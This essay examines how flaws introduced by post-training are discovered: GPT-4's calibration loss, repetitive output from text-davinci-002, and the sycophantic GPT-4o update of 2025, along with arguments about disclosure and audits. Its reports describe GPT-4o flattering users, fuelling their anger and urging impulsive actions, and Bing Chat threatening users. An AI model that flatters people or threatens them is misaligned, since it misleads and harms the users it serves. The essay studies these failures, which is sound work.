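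Anthropic does not return logprobs to ordinary customers. Developers can send Claude requests written for OpenAI's software, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists the logprobs setting as "Ignored". *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a 2026 Chinese edition of the same page, describes the logprobs field in the reply as always empty.

Base models have become scarcer too. OpenAI used to sell access to two, babbage-002 and davinci-002, both much weaker than GPT-4. According to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a guide for developers, the company was due to withdraw them on 28 September 2026 and suggested GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini instead, neither of which is a base model. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns from November no longer includes the pair, which fits that date. Paying customers therefore can't repeat the 2023 comparison on OpenAI's current commercial models, and researchers who want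 to make it have to use open models.

### How many answers a user would have to check

ChatGPT users get one answer at a time, without a probability. Suppose that ChatGPT did print its confidence, and that a user suspected that answers marked 90% were right only 80% of the time. The user could look up the truth of $n$ such answers and raise an alarm if too many were wrong. Suppose the user accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real problem (what statisticians call 80% power). The usual approximation gives

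$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 69.$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard normal curve with 5% and 20% of the area above them. Among 69 answers, the user should expect about 7 errors if the model's confidence is accurate and about 14 if the model is overconfident, and would conclude that it is overconfident at around 11 errors.

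All 69 answers must have roughly the same confidence. If only one answer in five came with a confidence near 90%, the user would need about 345 questions to collect 69 such answers. The user would also have to choose at random which answers to check. People tend instead to check the answers that seem odd, which makes a model look worse than it is, or the ones that matter most to them, which could bias the result either way.

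Showing that a model had got worse takes more checked answers, because the user has to estimate the accuracy of both versions. With the same error rates for the test, telling 90% accuracy from 80% requires about 157 checked answers from each version, or 314 in total.

Larger gaps are much easier to detect. If a model's confidence was 95% but it was right 80% of the time, which is compatible with GPT-4's plot, fewer than 30 checked answers would be enough to reveal the gap. A determined user could check that many in an afternoon. The main obstacle for ChatGPT users was that they never saw the model's confidence and had no base model to show that this confidence had once been accurate.

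In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, dynomight (2023), a blogger outside OpenAI, asked GPT-4 to estimate the probabilities of events in 5,000 questions from Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. Events that GPT-4 gave a 20% chance happened 35% to 40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened 60% to 75% of the time. Some of the questions were poor tests of forecasting because they were about strangers' travel plans or were written only to try out the website.

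In dynomight's test, GPT-4's forecasts were overconfident, but without forecasts from the base model, the test couldn't show that post-training was the cause. A commenter asked why dynomight had not used the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". OpenAI's chat interface did not return token probabilities until almost six weeks after the post went up on 6 November 2023.

### Confident errors are not evidence of the change

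Users noticed that chatbots could state falsehoods confidently, and OpenAI warned in its launch post that GPT-4 can be "confidently wrong". But even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. Of 1,000 answers given at 95% confidence, a calibrated model will get 50 wrong, while an overconfident model with 80% accuracy will get 200 wrong. A user who sees one of these errors can't tell which model made it.

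Many users could compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which they had used earlier. GPT-4 was more accurate and, on the medical questions, far better calibrated. Someone who kept careful records of both would have correctly concluded that GPT-4 was more reliable, and would have had no reason to suspect that RLHF had made its calibration worse.

Some early readers of the GPT-4 report doubted that the plots showed a fault. If a model judges that A is 80% likely to be right and B 20%, a user wants it to answer A every time, not four times in five. A model trained to be helpful should then give the letter A a probability near 100%. That number is the probability that the model says A, not that A is right, so plotting it as confidence will make a sensible assistant look overconfident.

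This is a good objection to treating the plots as evidence of harm to chatbot users. It is weaker for developers who use logprobs to decide which answers to check, because they need those probabilities to match the chance of being right. It also can't explain why the six open models that researchers tested on MMLU became worse at stating their confidence as a percentage, because reporting 95% confidence when the real figure is 80% doesn't make an assistant more helpful.

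### What people infer from a model's wording

Without probabilities, users have to judge an answer's reliability from its wording. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested how much the wording helps by putting 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, using 49 prompts. When the prompt simply asked the question, only about 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. The share rose to 16% when they asked the models to reason step by step, and to 65% when they asked directly for expressions of certainty.

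When the models did express confidence or doubt, their wording was weakly related to their accuracy. Emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. But answers that begin "I'm certain" are badly miscalibrated if almost half of them are wrong, and most users would never have seen even this weak signal because they don't ask models how sure they are.

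Zhou and colleagues used a 50-round game with an imaginary assistant to show how people learn how much to trust a model's wording. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Half of the assistant's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on it would score zero on average.

When emphatic answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong, the 25 players learned the rule within about 20 rounds. After that they relied on 99% of the emphatic answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. In the version with five early emphatic errors, 25 new players relied on 81% of the emphatic answers in the first 20 rounds, although only 66% were right. They also became slightly more likely to trust hedged answers, all of which were wrong. Zhou and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one kind of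 phrase can damage people's understanding of the others.

So people can learn to read a model's confidence from far fewer than 69 answers. But the game made this unusually easy, because players got feedback that chatbot users rarely get, and outside the planted errors the wording was a perfect guide. The groups were also small, all the players lived in the United States, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying.

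Better calibration could also have a drawback for users. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes a way to correct a model's confidence after training, warns that users may come to trust the model's answers more even though they can still be wrong. Even when a model's 90% confidence is accurate, one in ten of those answers is false, and the figure is useful only if users remember this.

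### Who noticed the GPT-4 plots

OpenAI's launch post led with GPT-4's abilities and mentioned the calibration loss only briefly. The company also released OpenAI Evals, software for testing models, and invited anyone to use it to report failures. As an example, it gave ten logic prompts that GPT-4 got wrong. Users can see failures of that kind in single answers, but they can learn almost nothing about calibration from ten wrong answers.

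Readers who follow AI research closely noticed the figure. Some saw it as a bad sign that training meant to make a model safer had made its confidence less accurate. Others thought it was good news, since a base model with accurate confidence seemed to offer a simple way to filter out invented answers. The plots didn't show that this would work, because they covered only the answer letters on multiple-choice questions. The public also couldn't get the base model's probabilities.

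The discussion under dynomight's post suggests that the finding was not widely known by November 2023. A commenter remarked that chat models were poorly calibrated while some base models were well calibrated, and dynomight, who had just tested 5,000 of GPT-4's forecasts, asked for a citation. Others supplied the GPT-4 report. One, the writer gwern, pointed to the exact page and later observed that a paper about GPT-4's performance in a forecasting tournament hadn't cited the result either. The *‘GPT calibration’ tag*, a reading list on gwern's website, lists the calibration passage as if it were a separate paper.

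Researchers now commonly start from this result. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites the GPT-4 report and a paper by Tian and colleagues as showing that post-training harms calibration, then examines why. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* also cites the report and uses a base model to recalibrate its post-trained version.

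The evidence that the wider public paid little attention is weaker, because it rests on how briefly OpenAI mentioned the loss and on one well-informed blogger who seems to have missed it. The claim is still plausible. An average gap between the probabilities a model gives to answer letters and its accuracy is hard to explain in a news story about a chatbot that could pass the bar exam, and readers couldn't have checked it.

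## Two failures that came to light through users

OpenAI itself found GPT-4's calibration loss, but people outside the company discovered two other side effects of post-training: repetitive output from an older OpenAI model in 2022, and flattery from ChatGPT in 2025.

### Repetition in text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, describes the narrow output of text-davinci-002, a post-trained model that OpenAI sold to developers. When janus asked "are bugs real?", the model replied almost every time that there is no one answer, and it gave most tokens in the reply a very high probability, often above 99%. OpenAI's base model davinci gave varied replies. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly across the numbers, while text-davinci-002 gave 97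 a much higher probability than the others.

Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the replies to the question about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense before they departed from the usual answer. When janus rewrote part of a reply and let the model continue, it often ended with the same sentence, sometimes word for word.

The post originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. Eleven days later, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reporting that several credible sources had indicated that OpenAI did not use RLHF on this model. For months janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people, and nobody had questioned the assumption. OpenAI had mentioned in a side note to a blog post that the models it sold used a "similar but slightly different" method from the one in its RLHF paper.

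OpenAI later published an index of its models. According to comments on the correction, the index listed text-davinci-002 as fine-tuned with supervised learning on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and confirms that text-davinci-002's successor, text-davinci-003, was the RLHF model. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, because the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned the behavior from their outputs.

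In March 2023 another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that text-davinci-003 did not share the preference for 97. It also found that one of janus's examples, a story whose narrator kept walking out, was not unique to the tuned model. At a temperature of 0.3, six of davinci's first ten completions ended with someone leaving. Commenters pointed out that davinci was the wrong comparison, because OpenAI had built both tuned models on a newer base model, code-davinci-002. One also objected that text-davinci-003's poems were far more monotonous than its predecessor's, regardless of how it chose random numbers.

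Outsiders noticed a real change in behaviour, but they misidentified the training method and disagreed about how general the problem was. The name "mode collapse" is still used, even though the original explanation was wrong. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern's website, now applies it to the loss of variety after either RLHF or instruction-tuning.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

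Most of the tests before release had looked good. OpenAI had run the update on its standard question sets, which cover subjects such as mathematics and coding as well as personality. It had also run an A/B test, comparing the ratings and usage of a small number of users who received the update with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch thought that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. The company released the update because of the A/B results and later said this was "the wrong call".

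Users complained at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, mentions a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it "has potential". On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

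In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken up. Willison (2025), a software developer, called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the second one, which describes the training. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

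The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it also counted thumbs-up ratings. If people approve of flattery, flattery raises both the reward in training and the score in the test. The expert testers' judgement didn't have this flaw, and Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was following the metrics instead of the testers.

It is unclear how much the testers knew. In its second account, OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the newspaper is right, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning and chose to rely on its metrics instead.

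Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, concludes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "hadn't run the right tests". Anthropic had already developed a suitable test in 2022.

Users' complaints didn't lead OpenAI to fix the whole problem either. It withdrew the most extreme version, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the milder one it restored, which dated from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. Since March, he and other leaders had been receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did.

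### How the three discoveries compare

| | GPT-4's calibration loss | text-davinci-002's repetition | GPT-4o's flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Dozens of answers checked against the truth | A few replies to the same prompt | One reply, in extreme cases |
| Access needed to see it | Base model and token probabilities | A developer account | A ChatGPT account |
| Existing metric | Yes, and OpenAI used it | No standard test | Yes, but not in OpenAI's launch tests |
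| Commercial incentive | Weak | Customers preferred tuned models | Higher daily use favoured release, complaints favoured withdrawal |
| Who found it | OpenAI | Outside researchers | Some expert testers, then users |
| What they missed or left open | The cause | The training method | The milder March version |

A large number of users helps most when one answer is enough to reveal the problem. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If just one in a million had received an absurdly flattering reply and posted it online, there would have been 500 examples in a week. Even millions of users are little help with calibration if each looks at only one answer, because one person has to check dozens to see the problem.

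Repetition is much easier to detect. Depending on the prompt, text-davinci-002 gave its favourite number a probability between about 10% and 70%. At 70%, three requests would produce that number at least twice 78% of the time:

$$3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.7^3 = 0.784.$$

If a model chose evenly among the 101 possible numbers, three requests would produce a repeat only about 3% of the time. A user who sees one may become suspicious after a minute or two, even without an answer key.

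Fortune (2025) mentions that a sycophantic model may give people different answers because of subtle differences in how they word a question, which a person who sees only one of those answers can't detect. A slight shift towards agreement would therefore be about as hard to notice as a calibration loss, which may be why the March version attracted fewer complaints.

Explaining a failure usually takes more access than noticing it. OpenAI could name a likely cause of the flattery within a week because it knew every change it had made to the training. Conjecture's researcher had the model's token probabilities and a base model for comparison, but lacked one fact about how OpenAI had trained the model. Access doesn't guarantee an explanation, though. OpenAI had everything it needed to investigate GPT-4's calibration loss but published no cause.

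A problem is easier to check for when a metric already exists. OpenAI could check calibration using MMLU and a standard measure of calibration error. Repetition had no such test, and researchers disagreed about how to measure it even after the problem had a name. The follow-up post used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token. A commenter replied that a model could have many ways to word its next line and still always write the same kind of poem.

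OpenAI's commercial incentives differed from case to case. Four employees told the *New York Times* that people in the A/B test of the GPT-4o update were more likely to return each day, which was a reason to release it. Once users were mocking the update in public, OpenAI had an equally good reason to withdraw it. For the older models, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that developers "overwhelmingly prefer" the instruction-following versions to the base versions, so the company had little commercial reason to look for lost variety. It had no obvious commercial reason to publish the calibration plots either, but doing so probably did little commercial harm, because few customers could have noticed the calibration loss or would have chosen another product because of it.

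### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI has argued for years that releasing models in stages uncovers problems that laboratory tests miss. According to *Lessons learned*, the company had prepared for political disinformation when it began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and people who used the model to act out racist fantasies. It had limited the length of generated text to hinder influence operations, then found in a pilot that such limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules.

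OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) drew a general principle from this experience, that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It appeared three weeks after the GPT-4 calibration plots, which were a laboratory finding. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also argues that releasing weaker systems early helps to avoid having only "one shot to get it right", but concedes that the balance could shift if the harms of release grow.

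OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the assumption about progress on which this argument depends. If AI improves continuously, each system resembles the next, and lessons from one apply to the next. If it improves in sudden jumps, experience with today's models is a poor guide to later ones, and caution matters more. OpenAI expected sudden jumps when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, but it has since come to see progress as continuous.

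The misuse examples are good evidence for OpenAI's position, because misuse depends on what users want to do, and no laboratory can list all of that in advance. The same reasoning doesn't apply to calibration, because a developer can test it before release with only the model and a set of questions.

The GPT-4o case supports OpenAI's argument less than it may seem to. The company concluded that real-world use helps it notice subtle changes in tone or style. But the gradual part of this release was the A/B test, and its results were misleadingly good. OpenAI's own testers had sensed the problem before the full release exposed it. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this criticism. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and planned to try some updates first on volunteers who would give feedback directly.

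Releasing a model also produces data that only the developer can count. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, an OpenAI team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Until then, the company's investigators had looked for fraud and foreign influence operations but had not searched conversations for psychological distress.

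### What the critics object to

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that researchers and policymakers neglect problems that are difficult to measure. They give the example of social bias, where openly prejudiced statements are easy to spot and fairly easy to train away, but subtler associations survive the same training. They don't discuss calibration, but it fits the pattern. A confident falsehood is easy to recognise, and a developer can correct that answer without changing how often the model's confidence is justified.

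They also object that knowledge of such problems depends on companies' willingness to share it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the behaviour but never published a report on the cause. Outsiders had a well-documented symptom and a guess about the training, much as janus had with text-davinci-002.

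OpenAI's second post about GPT-4o is a fair counterexample, since the company described its mistakes in some detail within about a week. But the flattery was already public, so staying silent would have protected the company very little. A company that finds a statistical failure nobody else can see is freer to choose whether to disclose it. Current and former employees of AI companies made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the companies have a good deal of information about their systems' limitations and cannot "all be relied upon to share it voluntarily".

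*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that companies may be reluctant to publish detailed reviews, especially when the results are negative, which is another reason to expect a skewed record. It adds that sharing details with regulators could lead companies to censor themselves. Compulsory disclosure may therefore have a drawback, because the easiest way for a company to avoid reporting an unwelcome measurement is not to make it.

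In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose a rule that would reduce this risk by specifying what to measure. Companies would test each model before and after adding safety measures and give both sets of results to approved government bodies. They found that leading companies rarely run both tests, and that what companies report is often too vague to be useful. Their proposal is about dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI's calibration plots use the same before-and-after comparison.

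The disclosure rules that governments have begun to adopt are narrower. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes emerging requirements for periodic reports on how developers assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These reports would probably not have to cover a few points of calibration error in a chatbot.

### Open weights as a third route

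Outsiders who have the weights of a base model and its tuned version can test for failures themselves, as in the calibration tests on Llama and Qwen, without waiting for a complaint or a company report. They can also apply measures invented after the model came out.

Weights alone don't reveal how a developer trained a model. With the weights of text-davinci-002, janus could have studied the repetition more closely but would still have had to guess whether RLHF was involved. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish access to a model's internals from access to its data, code and training methods. They argue that auditors need the second kind to trace a problem to a developer's decisions. A company can provide both kinds of access without publishing anything, for example by letting auditors run tests on its secure computers.

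Some useful tests need less access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit requires at least access to a model's outputs, and that AI systems suit this kind of test because auditors can question them as often as they like. By questioning a model many times, an outsider can find a statistical failure, as dynomight did with GPT-4's forecasts, but cannot detect a change from the base model.

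OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it ran on the company's computers. If OpenAI had published the weights, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using that version, which is a drawback of open release.

### Findings that nobody published

The public record can't show whether developers or users find more failures, because it includes only the internal findings that developers chose to publish. Suppose users have exposed two failures and a developer has published one. If the developer publishes everything it finds, users have found twice as many. If it publishes one finding in twenty, its single published result suggests that it has found about twenty, ten times as many as users.

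*Mysteries of mode collapse*, by janus, recounts a story from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had once overtrained a GPT model to produce text with positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. As far as Christiano knew, nobody at OpenAI investigated further. Outsiders heard of this example of collapse only because he mentioned it in conversation.

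With complete lists, researchers could estimate how many failures both channels miss. Ecologists do something similar when they catch animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If a developer had found 20 failures and users 10, with 5 on both lists, the estimated total would be

$$\frac{20 \times 10}{5} = 40.$$

Together, the two groups would have found 25 different failures, leaving about 15 undiscovered. But the method is reliable only if being on one list doesn't change a failure's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful, since users tend to find failures that are visible in a few answers, while laboratories tend to find those they already have a metric for. This difference would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The larger obstacle is that no developer publishes such a list.

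*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) examines arrangements in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company, as the research organisation METR has done in pilot projects. One modest improvement it considers is to let the company block publication of the findings but require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. Outsiders could then count the assessments that produced no public findings, though they couldn't tell whether the evaluators had found nothing or the company had withheld the results.
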